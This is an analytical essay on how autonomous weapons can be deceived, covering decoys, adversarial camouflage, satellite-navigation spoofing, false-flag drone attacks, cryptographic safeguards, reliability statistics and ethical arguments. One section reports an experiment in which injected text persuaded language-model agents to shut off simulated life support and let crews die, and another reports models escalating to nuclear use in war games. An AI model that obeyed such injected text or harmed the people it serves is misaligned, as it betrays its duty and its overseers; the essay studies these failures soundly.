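An opponent may hide a target so that the weapon does not fire. He may also trick the weapon into firing at something harmless, wasting a missile on an inflatable tank or massacring the passengers of a bus. Or he may try to get two other countries to fight by making an attack look like the work of one of them.

Guarding against fake targets can make it easier for an opponent to hide real ones, and vice versa. Suppose an opponent can fool each of two sensors one time in ten, and fooling one doesn't help him fool the other. If the weapon fires only when both sensors report a target, he can fake a target one time in 100 but hide a real one 19 times in 100, because he needs to blind only one sensor. If the weapon fires when either sensor reports a target, he can fake one 19 times in 100 but hide a real one only one time in 100. A ship's crew on an empty sea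 might reasonably prefer the second rule, but a weapon near civilians must require both reports.

The law of war permits much of this deception. Additional Protocol I allows camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as ruses of war, although it forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by pretending to be a civilian. A military therefore has to expect decoys wherever it sends an autonomous weapon, and it can't excuse the weapon's mistakes by calling the decoys foul play.

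### Painted trucks and inflatable aircraft

Russia has begun painting military trucks with zebra stripes and black-and-white swirls. Experts quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* think the patterns are meant to confuse software, since they hardly hide a truck from people. Russian vehicles often have similar camouflage, so a striped truck may not resemble any picture the software was trained on. This mechanism is plausible, but the experts gave no measurement of how well it works.

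Ukrainian developers can retrain their software on striped trucks, but the Russians can then change the paint. Retraining could also put more civilian drivers at risk, because software that accepts a truck in any pattern as a target has fewer features to distinguish military trucks from civilian ones.

Laboratory research supports the mechanism. *PBCAT* (2025), a paper on defending object detectors, describes earlier work in which researchers computed clothing patterns that hid the wearer from leading detectors. Some patterns worked from several angles, and some resembled ordinary camouflage. These tricks are harder to perform outdoors than on a computer because, as *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) explains, a printed pattern must keep working as the light, the distance and the wearer's posture change, and despite distortion from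 the printer and the camera. The paper claims that its method copes with these conditions substantially better. This research is good evidence that the weakness exists, but it concerns civilian detectors, so it can't reliably show how often the weakness would defeat a military system.

*PBCAT* proposes training detectors on examples designed to fool them. A detector that passes such training can resist the tricks its trainers thought of, but a new trick may still fool it, and may fool every drone that uses the same software.

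Hiding a person from a weapon's detector can lead to a wrongful killing if the weapon relies on that detector to hold its fire. Suppose a drone may strike a vehicle only when its camera detects nobody standing nearby. If the detector misses a bystander, the rule won't prevent the strike.

Decoys deceive by attracting fire. On 26 January 2026, a Russian unit flew a drone into a dummy F-16 fighter at a Ukrainian airfield. The dummy was made of rubber or wood, with drooping wings and an air intake of the wrong shape, and the unit later admitted it had hit a dummy, according to Večernji list's *VIDEO Neugodno iznenađenje*. The Russians use dummies too. UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* describes uniformed mannequins in pickup trucks with mock machine guns, parked along roads in occupied Ukraine, probably to attract American Hornet-2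 drones, which can find targets by machine vision. There is no reliable evidence yet on whether the mannequins attract these drones. They endanger people in any case, because a drone that attacks a mannequin beside a highway may hit passing drivers.

These cases don't show how a fully autonomous weapon would perform. According to Meduza's *How drones came to decide the war in Ukraine* (2026), every drone in the war so far has needed at least one human operator, and a spokesperson for Brave1, Ukraine's state-backed defence technology platform, said that a human always authorises the strike. So the decoys have fooled people and software working together, and we can't say which would do worse alone.

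Decoys are cheap. El Español's *Cazas de combate y tanques hinchables "low cost"* (2026) reports that Chinese manufacturers sell inflatable copies of fighter aircraft, some for a few hundred dollars. The Russian Gerbera drone costs perhaps $10,000 and looks much like the $50,000 Shahed attack drone on radar, according to Lrytas' *Kodėl Rusija pradėjo bijoti Ukrainos dronų-masalų?* (2025). About half the attack drones that Russia launches may be such decoys. If defenders can't tell the two apart on radar, a drone on the screen has only about an even chance of being a Shahed. They still can't ignore it, because some Gerberas carry small warheads.

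Both sides in the Ukraine war use decoys. Ukrainian military sources told Euromaidan Press that their decoys draw Russian fire, and that armed drones fly past while the defenders reload (*Russians discover Ukraine uses decoy drones, just like them*, 2025). An adviser to Ukraine's defence minister said that Russia has also fitted mock air-to-air missiles to Shaheds to draw the attention of Ukrainian interceptor units (Kyiv Post, *Russia Fits Fake Missiles on Shahed Drones to Mislead Ukrainian Defenses*). When a missile destroys a plywood drone, nobody dies and the defender loses only the missile. The air war therefore shows that an opponent can make defenders fire at large numbers of decoys, but it is much weaker evidence of how often he could make them shoot the wrong people.

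The natural defence is to compare sensors that measure different things. A thermal camera can reveal an inflatable jet that is as cold as the tarmac, and a radio receiver can reveal one that never transmits. Even if all the sensors agree, the object could still be a decoy, because some manufacturers advertise decoys that imitate an aircraft's heat and radio signals as well as its shape. El Español relied only on the manufacturers' claims that these decoys work.

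Each additional kind of sensor makes a convincing decoy more expensive. An army that only wants to waste its enemy's ammunition will stop buying decoys once they cost nearly as much as the real thing, but someone who wants to start a war may be willing to pay far more.

### Ships at an airport

A navigation receiver works out its position from faint satellite signals. A stronger transmitter nearby can drown them out (jamming) or imitate them (spoofing). On 28 February 2026, within a day of the first American and Israeli strikes on Iran, interference disrupted the navigation of more than 1,100 commercial ships in the region. Hunt (2026) reported in *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming* that ships' instruments placed them at airports, at a nuclear power plant and on Iranian land. By June, 970 ships a day were being jammed in the Strait of Hormuz, an expert told a British parliamentary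 hearing covered in The National's *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (2026).

The interference was probably not aimed at most of those ships. Analysts quoted in The Insider's *At least 1,000 civilian ships in the Persian Gulf* thought several coastal states might be interfering with the signals, possibly including Iran, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. The interference can make it harder to strike those states with satellite-guided weapons.

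Spoofing is often harder to notice than jamming because it supplies a false position, which the crew or the computer may accept, instead of making the position disappear. This is especially dangerous for an autonomous weapon because many of its limits are geographic. A drone can reliably stay 500 feet from every school only if its calculated position is accurate. An opponent who shifts that calculated position by a kilometre in effect moves all of those boundaries without altering the software.

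A weapon can guard against deception by checking whether its sensor readings are physically consistent. On 10 March, ships off the Emirates seemed to be sailing in straight lines towards the Strait of Hormuz. The tracking company MarineTraffic recognised the tracks as false by comparing them with the ships' reported headings and their other movements (Schuler, 2026, *Electronic Fog of War*). A drone can similarly compare its satellite position with its motion-sensor readings and with camera images of the area below.

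Such a check detects deception only when the false data are physically impossible. It misses, for example, a slow drift that stays within the sensors' normal error. *High-Order Liquid Evidence Modeling for Continuous and Subtle GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2026), a paper on self-driving cars, cites research in which an attacker could still mislead production-grade systems that combine several sensors.

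Drones that fly together can also check their positions against one another. This fails if the opponent shifts every drone's apparent position by the same amount, because the distances between the drones remain correct. *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax* (2026) looks for small discrepancies that reveal where the signals come from. In one test with 16 drones in a static formation, a method detected the attack 9 per cent of the time with the satellites in their 03:00 positions and 69 per cent with them in their 15:00 positions. When the formation turned, these figures rose to 88 and 100 per cent. Averaging the results for the two times would misrepresent the protection, because satellite orbits are public and an opponent can choose when to attack.

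Some false signals are easier to detect by checking historical records than by checking whether the reported movement is physically possible. In November 2026, ship-tracking sites showed an Iranian supertanker called the Khat Shekan apparently sailing out past an American blockade. Ships broadcast their own names and positions, and the system can't confirm that a broadcast is true. Bloomberg's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026) reports that the ship probably doesn't exist. It had no registration number from the International Maritime Organization and no earlier voyages, and several other tracking services didn't show it. Inventing a broadcast is much easier than inventing years of port calls. But tankers carrying sanctioned Iranian oil have also used the identities of demolished ships, which have genuine histories.

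### Someone else's drone

On 25 March 2026, a Ukrainian drone carrying explosives hit the chimney of the Auvere power station in Estonia. Others came down in Latvia and Lithuania within about 48 hours. Ukraine had been attacking Russian ports on the Baltic. Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026) reports that officials and analysts considered Russian jamming and spoofing a likely cause. It was unclear whether Russia had steered the drones into NATO countries or just driven them away from its ports. Some targets were also up to 1,000 kilometres from Ukraine, far enough for small navigational errors to become large ones.

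Ukrainian officials say Russia is deliberately diverting Ukrainian drones into NATO countries, and Russia has gained from the incidents whether or not it intended them. The Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's strikes inside Russia became a headache for its NATO allies* reports that a crash near a Latvian oil depot in May set off a political crisis that ended with the prime minister announcing her resignation. Days later, a NATO fighter shot down a suspected Ukrainian drone over Estonia. Russia's foreign intelligence service claimed, without evidence, that Ukraine was using Latvian territory for its attacks, and added that it knew where Latvia's decision-makers were.

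NATO and Ukraine did not fight, partly because the damage was slight and there was time to investigate. According to UNIAN's *Росія тероризує НАТО українськими дронами*, which summarises a report in The Times, electronic interference may have diverted about ten drones since March, and none had killed anyone. A former Latvian defence official said that it can take several days to establish who is responsible for such an incident. Sytas and Golubkova (2026) report in *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* that at least four more drones strayed into Baltic airspace in November.

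Poland's defence minister said in July that Russia had captured many Ukrainian drones and might use them in a false-flag attack, meaning one that appears to come from somebody else (*Russia may use captured Ukrainian drones against Poland and Baltics, Warsaw warns*, Defense News, 2026). Lithuania gave a similar warning in August (*Russia plotting 'false flag' using Ukrainian drones, Lithuania warns*, Euronews, 2026). The officials were describing a possible attack rather than one that had happened, and the Kremlin had already dismissed earlier warnings of a Russian attack as "scare stories".

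An attacker could launch a captured drone so that another country is blamed, and no sensor can rule this out. Investigators who found Ukrainian parts in the wreck would be right about who built the drone but might be wrong about who launched it. An automatic rule that retaliated against whichever country uses that type of drone would make the same mistake in seconds, even with excellent sensors and a perfectly accurate identification of the drone. The main safeguard is allowing time to find out who launched it before retaliating.

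### What a code can prove

Cryptography offers a much firmer defence, but only for messages. It can show who sent a message and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the message is true. NORAD itself sent the false warnings of June 1980 over its own lines, so any digital signatures it had put on them would have been valid. Many of the readings that an autonomous weapon fires on, such as the radar echo of an enemy missile, aren't messages and have no signature to check.

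Navigation signals can be partly protected against deception. Europe's Galileo satellites now authenticate their navigation data, so a receiver can check that Galileo produced it. But the receiver calculates its position from when the signals arrive, so a genuine signal that arrives late gives a false position.

Military aircraft carry encrypted identification equipment, known as "identification, friend or foe". An operator's equipment sends a coded question, and a friendly aircraft uses a secret key to compute the answer. A correct answer proves that something within range holds the current key, but not which object on the screen gave the answer. An operator on the Vincennes probably matched an unencrypted reply to the wrong aircraft. A correct answer is still a good reason to hold fire. A missing answer is weaker evidence and a poor reason to shoot, because airliners don't hold the key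 and the equipment on a friendly aircraft can break.

Signed commands protect the link between a weapon and its owners. The sender uses a secret key to compute a short code from an order, and the weapon rejects any order whose code doesn't match. If the order also carries a time and a serial number, an enemy can't record it and resend it later. A valid signature then proves that someone who controls the key approved this exact order for this occasion, but that person may have stolen the key or may be a commander relying on a false radar picture.

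Signing an order also doesn't guarantee that it arrives. If a drone continues its hunt after losing contact, an enemy with a jammer can prevent its owners from calling it back. If the drone must keep receiving signed permission to continue, the same jammer can disarm it. Over a town, it is clearly better for the drone to be disarmed than to keep hunting. The frigate's crew hardly face this choice, because they can run a cable from the operator's console to the gun.

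Coded locks on nuclear weapons, which Americans call permissive action links, stop a thief or an officer acting without authorization from using a warhead unless they have the right code. Entering the code shows that the person has it and, if it has stayed secret, that the leadership released it. The code works equally well if the leadership released it because of a false warning. Releasing it early also removes part of the protection. The message that activated Perimeter contained part of the codes that unlocked the missiles, so afterwards a launch depended more on the system's sensors and on whoever was in the bunker.

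Under the two-person rule, two authorised people must act together before a weapon can launch. This prevents a launch by a single traitor or an officer who has lost his mind, but two officers who read the same display can both be misled by its errors. Requiring two copies of one program to agree instead would lose nearly all the rule's value, because an input that deceived one copy would deceive the other.

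### When the trigger reads text

Unlike a radar, a language-model agent, which reads text and acts through software tools, can change its goal because of something it reads. In *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked*, Habdank (2026) tested how far this can go. He gave agents control of life support in a simulated lunar base and instructed them to keep its four crew members alive. The sensor readings were accurate throughout, but from the seventh shift onward, the messages that the agents had to read also contained text arguing that keeping the crew alive was not their task.

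Habdank ran 893 episodes, of which 720 passed technical checks. In 35 of them, the whole crew died while the agent kept life support off. In 38 full-length episodes without any such text, no agent switched life support off.

The results varied greatly with the model and with how the instructions described the channel that carried the text. The table shows the number of episodes in which an agent shut down life support. It covers the models that Habdank tested with the longer version of his instructions. In the trusted condition, Habdank told the agents to treat the channel as the source of their assignment. In the peer condition, the text came from another system that had no authority over them.

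| Model | Trusted channel | Peer channel |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 22 |
| Grok 4.7 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 16 of 17 | 2 of 24 |
| GPT-6 | 1 of 33 | not tested |

Claude Sonnet 5 never shut down life support in 13 episodes across three kinds of channel, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in five of ten. Shutdowns were not always fatal. In the trusted condition, GPT-5.6 usually turned the equipment back on after the air got worse, and none of its 17 episodes ended with the whole crew dead. Grok 4.6 kept it off in all eight of its episodes, and everyone died in seven.

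These figures don't estimate how often such an attack would succeed against a real system. Habdank selected the texts because they worked, mainly against Grok, and used different ones for different model families. The groups were also small. He tested the newer models with texts that had defeated their predecessors, so GPT-6 may be safer in general or only against those texts. In three-quarters of its recorded episodes, Grok 4.7 wrote that it was in a simulation, and did so before the hostile text arrived. An agent might behave differently if it believed the crew were real. The agents were also running an air supply rather than operating a weapon.

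The experiment shows that correct sensors aren't enough. The agents kept the equipment off even though they could read that carbon dioxide was rising and, in some episodes, that people were dying. In 70 of the 90 lethal-attack episodes with a shutdown, the agent acted before the text had named any equipment, so screening the text for dangerous requests would often have found nothing.

Authentication could even have made matters worse. Grok 4.7 received identical text in the trusted and peer conditions but obeyed it only when it seemed to come with authority. An attacker who had broken into an authenticated command channel would have had that authority. Habdank concludes that designers should decide outside the model which channels are allowed to change a life-critical duty, and should check an agent's actions as it takes them, as well as the text it reads.

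For a weapon, this would mean a separate and much simpler program between the agent and the gun, holding limits that people had set and that no message to the agent could change. On the frigate, it might allow fire only at objects that skim the waves at 300 metres a second, where no airliner flies. A forger could still make the gun fire at an empty patch of sea. To make it shoot down an airliner, he would have to falsify the radar's measurements of the aircraft's height and speed, which is far harder than writing a persuasive message.

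## Is it enough to make fewer mistakes than people do?

Soldiers also misread what they see, and some of them kill civilians on purpose. Defenders of autonomous weapons can therefore argue that critics apply the wrong standard, because a weapon that sometimes kills the wrong person may still be worth using if the soldiers it replaces would have wrongly killed more people.

*The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, 2010) gives the best-known version of this argument. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, doesn't expect any machine to behave perfectly in war, but he is convinced that one could behave better than soldiers. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when the target is uncertain. Its sensors can outperform human eyes, and it can combine information from many sources far faster than a person. It feels no fear or anger, and it need not suffer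 from "scenario fulfilment", which Navy doctors suspected in the crew of the Vincennes. A robot working beside soldiers could also report their crimes.

Arkin backs this up with a 2006 report from the US Surgeon General's Office on American troops in Iraq. About 10 per cent said that they had mistreated noncombatants, by hitting or kicking them or damaging property unnecessarily. Seventeen per cent agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Forty-five per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. Angry troops were about twice as likely to behave unethically. This is good evidence that anger and loyalty lead to abuse, but the report doesn't measure how often soldiers wrongly kill people, which is the rate a machine would have to improve on.

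Only some of Arkin's reasons favour removing the person from the decision. A drone pilot in Nevada is in no more danger than a robot, and the same sensors and computers can inform her decision. An unarmed robot with a camera could record a crime just as well. The remaining reasons are the machine's speed and its freedom from fear, anger and wishful perception. The Vincennes supports the last of these less than Arkin supposes, because the ship's own computer may have contributed to the mistake.

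Arkin also lists motives for killing civilians, from revenge to ethnic cleansing, and says that such thinking is alien to artificial intelligence. The absence of these motives helps if the danger is that soldiers will kill civilians on their own initiative. But if a commander orders a massacre, a machine can carry it out without sharing the commander's motive, whereas some soldiers would refuse. Arkin cites a Second World War study in which only 15 per cent of the men interviewed had fired at the enemy, although 80 per cent had had the chance. Historians dispute that figure, but if soldiers are at all reluctant to kill, their reluctance has spared people whom an obedient machine would have shot.

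### How the ethical governor would check a shot

Arkin's safeguard is the "ethical governor", a program that sits between a robot's controller and its weapons. The name comes from the device that kept James Watt's steam engines within safe limits. When the controller proposes a shot, the governor checks it in four steps:

1. Identification: the sensors supply a label, such as "combatant", and a measure of certainty. If the certainty is below a threshold that people set for the mission, the robot holds fire and may move to get a better look.
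2. Prohibitions: the governor turns maps and sensor readings into statements such as "the target is near a hospital", and compares them with rules drawn from the law of war and the mission's orders. If the shot would break any of these rules, the governor blocks it.
3. Obligation: an order must require force against this type of target. Without one, the robot holds fire even if nothing forbids the shot.
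4. Proportionality: the governor searches the available weapons and release points for the combination that would stop the target with the least harm to others. If even that harm is too great for the target's military importance, it blocks the shot.

The governor shows the operator which rule blocked a shot. Two people must approve any change to the stored laws of war, which protects civilians from a single officer who wants to kill them but not from a government whose officers agree to do so.

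Arkin and his colleagues tested a prototype in simulation. In one scenario, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral inside its designated kill zone, and the governor blocked the attack because it classified the cemetery as cultural property. In another, an enemy convoy was stopped near a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. The team had invented the figures for the weapons' effects and for how much harm each level of military importance could justify. In a real weapon, someone would have to decide how many civilian deaths would be acceptable to destroy a convoy, and the governor would apply that decision.

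The governor can enforce a rule, but it can't correct a wrong label. Like an interlock, it would probably have stopped the Iranian crew that shot down Flight 752 without permission. It would not have saved the two aircraft that Patriot mistook for missiles in 2003, since no rule forbids shooting at an incoming missile. Engineers could also fit a governor to a weapon that isn't autonomous, such as a drone with a human pilot, so that neither the pilot nor the software could fire alone.

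Arkin acknowledges that recognising combatants remains a daunting problem. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he limits his claim to narrow situations, mainly in wars between states, and supports a moratorium until the technology meets international standards. But he adds that if robots could obey the law of war better than soldiers, there might be a moral duty to use them. In a 2017 chapter for the United Nations' disarmament office (UNODA), he wrote that ethical autonomy was still in the early stages of basic research and probably a decade or two from the battlefield.

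The strongest part of his argument is that governments may have a duty to use these machines. If the machines would kill fewer civilians, a government that refused to use them would have to justify the additional deaths to the victims' families.

### Reliable in whose hands, and where?

A single accuracy figure can't show whether machines would do better than people. Wood, in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, starts with the simplest test, how often a rifle jams. A rifle that almost never jams in a laboratory may jam more often in a forest and more often still in a sandy desert. The user matters too, because a trained marine regularly clears the sand out. So we should ask whether a weapon is reliable for a particular task, place and user.

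An autonomous weapon depends on even more people. Wood estimates that one robotic rifleman would need at least a roboticist, a computer scientist and an armaments specialist to keep it working. He concludes that we should compare people using autonomous weapons with people using other weapons, instead of comparing a machine's laboratory score with a soldier's record.

The following invented error rates show how a trial could mislead. The machine does better than soldiers on open ground and worse in towns.

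| Who fires | Open ground | Town | Trial with 90% of encounters on open ground | War with 80% of encounters in towns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 1% | 10% | 1.9% | 8.2% |
| Soldiers | 3% | 5% | 3.2% | 4.6% |
| Machine on open ground, soldiers in towns | 1% | 5% | 1.4% | 4.2% |

The machine makes far fewer mistakes than the soldiers in the trial, but in the war it makes nearly twice as many as they would have. A commander who knows the separate figures can get fewer mistakes than either would make alone by using the machine only on open ground. This supports Arkin's restriction to narrow situations, and it is why Wood thinks that doubts about reliability can't justify a single verdict on all autonomous weapons.

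A weapon can also work as designed and still hit the wrong thing. Wood's example is the anti-radiation missile, which homes in on the strongest radio source and generally can't tell a military transmitter from a civilian one. If a crew fires it where both are transmitting and it destroys the civilian one, the missile has behaved predictably and the crew have been negligent. He is right about the crew, but his argument makes the manufacturer's figures less useful as a defence of the weapon. If reliability depends on the user, an army with poorly trained crews can't count on matching the results that the manufacturer's engineers achieved.

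A lower error rate can also lead to more mistakes in total if there are more engagements. Soldiers who wrongly kill someone in 2 per cent of 1,000 engagements make 20 mistakes. Machines with half that error rate make 50 if they are cheap enough for the army to fight 5,000 engagements. Leveringhaus (2022) adds in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?* that autonomous weapons wouldn't replace soldiers like for like, so soldiers would go on making their own mistakes alongside the machines.

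### A thousand soldiers and a thousand machines

Suppose 1,000 soldiers each decide once whether to shoot, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of getting it wrong. On average they will make 20 mistakes, and the total will nearly always be between 10 and 30. Suppose instead that 1,000 identical machines make these decisions, and that they share one flaw. Conditions on the day have a 1 per cent chance of triggering it, and if they do, every machine shoots the wrong person. The machines average 10 mistakes, half as many as the soldiers, but they make 1,000 mistakes on one day in 100 and none on the rest.

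Someone who cares only about the expected number of wrongful deaths should choose the machines. But there is good reason to care also about whether the deaths happen all at once, because a thousand killings in an afternoon could destroy a village or start a war, and nobody would have time to learn from the first few. The soldiers are the better choice if 1,000 mistakes at once are more than twice as bad as 1,000 mistakes spread over many separate days.

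Soldiers' mistakes aren't fully independent either. They may share a bad map, a frightened officer or a rumour. If e is the chance of a mistake in each of n decisions, and ρ is the correlation between any two mistakes, the standard deviation of the total is

√(n × e × (1 − e) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

This is about 4 if the soldiers' mistakes are independent, about 32 if their correlation is only 0.05, and about 99 for the machines, whose correlation is 1. A realistic army lies between independence and perfect correlation, so the difference between soldiers and machines is smaller than the example suggests, but it doesn't disappear.

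A shared flaw can even be an advantage if people find it early. Suppose the commander sends out ten machines, checks the results before sending more, and stops if something has gone wrong. The flaw then kills ten people instead of 1,000, and the average number of mistakes falls from ten to 0.1. Engineers can also correct the flaw in every copy, which is much easier than training 1,000 soldiers out of a bad habit. But somebody has to notice the mistakes and be able to recall the machines. Leveringhaus asks how an operator would regain control of an autonomous submarine at an undisclosed position on the high seas.

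### Thirty thousand clean trials

A test can show that an error is rare only if it includes enough trials to give the error a fair chance of appearing. If a weapon wrongly fires with probability e in each trial, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without a mistake is (1 − e)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below e, testers need about 3/e trials without a mistake, which is enough to bring that chance down to 5 per cent. For an error rate of one in 10,000, that means about 30,000 trials. If the weapon makes one mistake, they need about 47,000 trials in total to support the same claim.

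Testing the less ambitious claim that a weapon errs less often than people do takes far fewer trials. The soldiers in the example are wrong 2 per cent of the time, so 149 trials without an error would be enough. But weapons that monitor large numbers of harmless people or aircraft need much lower error rates. Patriot missiles shot down friendly aircraft twice in 2003, about once for every 20,000 sorties, and showing that a successor was better would take about 60,000 encounters without an error.

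At 100 realistic trials a day, 30,000 trials would take 300 days. A software update during that time could introduce a new flaw, so the earlier trials might no longer count. The trials also have to vary in the conditions that could make the weapon fail. Wood mentions that glare from snow can hinder optical sensors. If a weapon fails only in snow, 30,000 summer trials would not reveal the failure. Simulation can provide millions of trials, including some in snow, but only for situations that somebody thought to simulate.

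Defenders might object that nobody puts a soldier through 30,000 trials either. This complaint about a double standard is fair, especially when the machine is replacing a few soldiers in one place. It is weaker when an army plans to make 100,000 copies, because they could all share a hidden fault, while one soldier's fault usually stays with that soldier. Armies also have long experience of the mistakes people make when they are frightened or tired.

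### What we know about current systems

Armed forces publish little about how well their targeting software works outside tests. One of the few public examples is from 2021, when Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental program that had learned to find a missile in images taken at a slant. When it had to find several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was badly calibrated, reporting about 90 per cent confidence but being right only about a quarter of the time. Newer software may well do better, but the example shows how a weapon that did well in tests could become dangerous after a small change in viewing angle.

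Researchers have published more about language models, mostly by having them play war games. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) used five models, all now obsolete, to run eight imaginary countries. All five escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) had three much newer models play rival nuclear powers. They reasoned with more sophistication about deception and each other's intentions, but they were no more restrained, using nuclear weapons in most games and never choosing to give in.

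These games test strategy, and they don't reveal whether a model can recognise a surrendering soldier. A model may also behave differently when it takes the situation to be a game. To compare the models with human leaders, researchers would need people to play the same games under the same conditions.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive accepted that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence (Amodei, 2026). But he wrote that today's frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" for them and lack the judgment that professional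 troops show every day. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the department on improving reliability, but the department had not accepted.

Amodei views soldiers much more favourably than Arkin does, though Amodei is discussing current models and Arkin is discussing future robots. Amodei's statement deserves some weight because Anthropic knows its models well and was risking a large customer, but it contains no test results for outsiders to check.

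Other developers' views are less clear. A senior official told Axios that OpenAI, Google and xAI had been more willing to work with the Pentagon, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic still won't give the Pentagon unrestricted access to its AI models* (2026). This is one party's account of its negotiations, and it doesn't show that any of the three considers its models reliable enough to choose whom to kill.

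In March 2026, the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that a California court rejected one designation in August, partly because it found the government was retaliating against Anthropic for speaking out. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one.

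The department also based its case on reliability, but it feared the opposite mistake. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the court found it reasonable to worry that a critical defence system running on Claude might "fail to engage". According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The department argued that people could die if a model refused to cooperate mid-operation.

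This argument is serious because a frigate's crew who depend on an automatic gun may die if it doesn't fire, and any comparison between machines and soldiers has to include those deaths. The same model can also shoot at the wrong people one day and refuse a necessary shot the next. But there is little evidence for the department's worry when it comes to weapons. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that Anthropic had resolved the refusals, and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the model after delivery.

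The court asked whether the department's concern was reasonable and gave the government the benefit of the doubt on national security. It didn't decide whether Claude was fit to control a weapon. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought Congress had written the law to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to punish an American company for openly building in safety restrictions. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

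### The school in Minab

A strike on an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab, beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, killed an estimated 120 children. Supporters of automation could cite it as a failure of human targeting. In June 2026, Bloomberg News reported that the Pentagon had announced an investigation, but reported no findings. Without findings, we can't say whether somebody misread an image, used an old map, aimed at the base and missed, or made some other mistake.

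We also can't treat the strike as a purely human failure, because the Bloomberg News report doesn't establish whether any software contributed to it. Bloomberg reports that American forces had Anthropic's tools available for operations in Iran, though the Pentagon says that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets.

The cause of the strike matters to Arkin's argument. If a tired analyst overlooked a playground, a machine might have noticed it. Targeting experts told Bloomberg News that software could, for example, compare targets with public maps and alert a person to anything odd. Software could help in this way without controlling the weapon. But if the military's records wrongly listed the school as part of the base, an autonomous weapon using those records would have struck it too. Even with a complete account of one strike, we wouldn't know how often people make such mistakes.

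### Being killed by a machine

Some critics would object even to a machine that never killed anyone by mistake. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) explains that, on this view, how someone comes to be killed matters as well as the death itself. People who in effect leave the decision to a machine fail, on this view, to respect the dignity of the person it kills. The objection is strongest against weapons that target people directly, and it hardly applies to a ship's gun that shoots at missiles. The ICRC thinks that concerns about dignity, human agency and responsibility might together rule out all anti-personnel autonomous weapons.

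A civilian caught in a war might well prefer a 1 per cent risk of being killed by a machine to a 2 per cent risk of being killed by a soldier. Critics who reject the machine on her behalf are doubling her risk to protect her dignity. They can reply, as many deontologists believe, that dignity shouldn't be traded for fewer deaths. But that reply is awkward when the person who would bear the extra risk would gladly make the trade.

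Leveringhaus's main answer is that killing with ordinary weapons is no more respectful. When a soldier fires a mortar shell towards enemy positions, it kills whoever is standing where it lands, and nobody has chosen that person over the one next to him. An autonomous weapon that picks one enemy soldier out of three is equally impersonal, and in both cases a person has already decided to attack enemy soldiers. So if killing someone with a mortar shell doesn't violate his dignity, it is hard to see why killing him with an autonomous weapon would.

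Critics might say that the mortar crew at least know what it is to risk their lives, while a machine does not understand death. Leveringhaus replies by pointing to NATO's bombing during the Kosovo war, when pilots flew at 15,000 feet, never saw the people below, and released their bombs at coordinates that others had given them. If killing with respect requires the killer to have the value of each victim's life in mind, much of modern warfare does not meet that requirement. He concludes that either all these ways of killing threaten human dignity, which is an argument for pacifism, or none of them does.

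Leveringhaus thinks something is still lost when a machine replaces the person. A pilot has to release the bomb and can decide not to, out of pity or doubt, even when the law allows the attack. Once people have sent out an autonomous weapon, no one is there to reconsider. Leveringhaus accepts that saving enough lives could outweigh this loss, but he says the weapon's defenders must prove that it would save them. In *Robots and Respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow goes further. He concedes that the case for calling these weapons evil in themselves is weaker than some critics have claimed, but he thinks it is strong enough to support a ban.

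The comparison with shells and bombs works best on a battlefield, where the law lets armies kill enemy soldiers they can't see. It does much less to justify a state's sentry gun on a peaceful border, because the police there would have no right to fire shells either.

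## What conditions do governments set?

On 4 September 2026, government experts meeting in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed by consensus on elements for a possible instrument on autonomous weapons. The convention is a 1980 treaty with 128 member states, and its protocols already restrict mines and incendiary weapons and ban blinding lasers. The elements are not binding, but they show how far governments agree on the control condition, which requires people to set the limits of a weapon's action, foresee its effects and be able to stop it.

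According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair said the elements cover any weapon capable of identifying, selecting and engaging targets without a person, whatever its designers built it for. This definition includes a drone sent to find tanks for itself but seems to exclude one sent against a column of tanks that officers have picked out.

### Four measures of control

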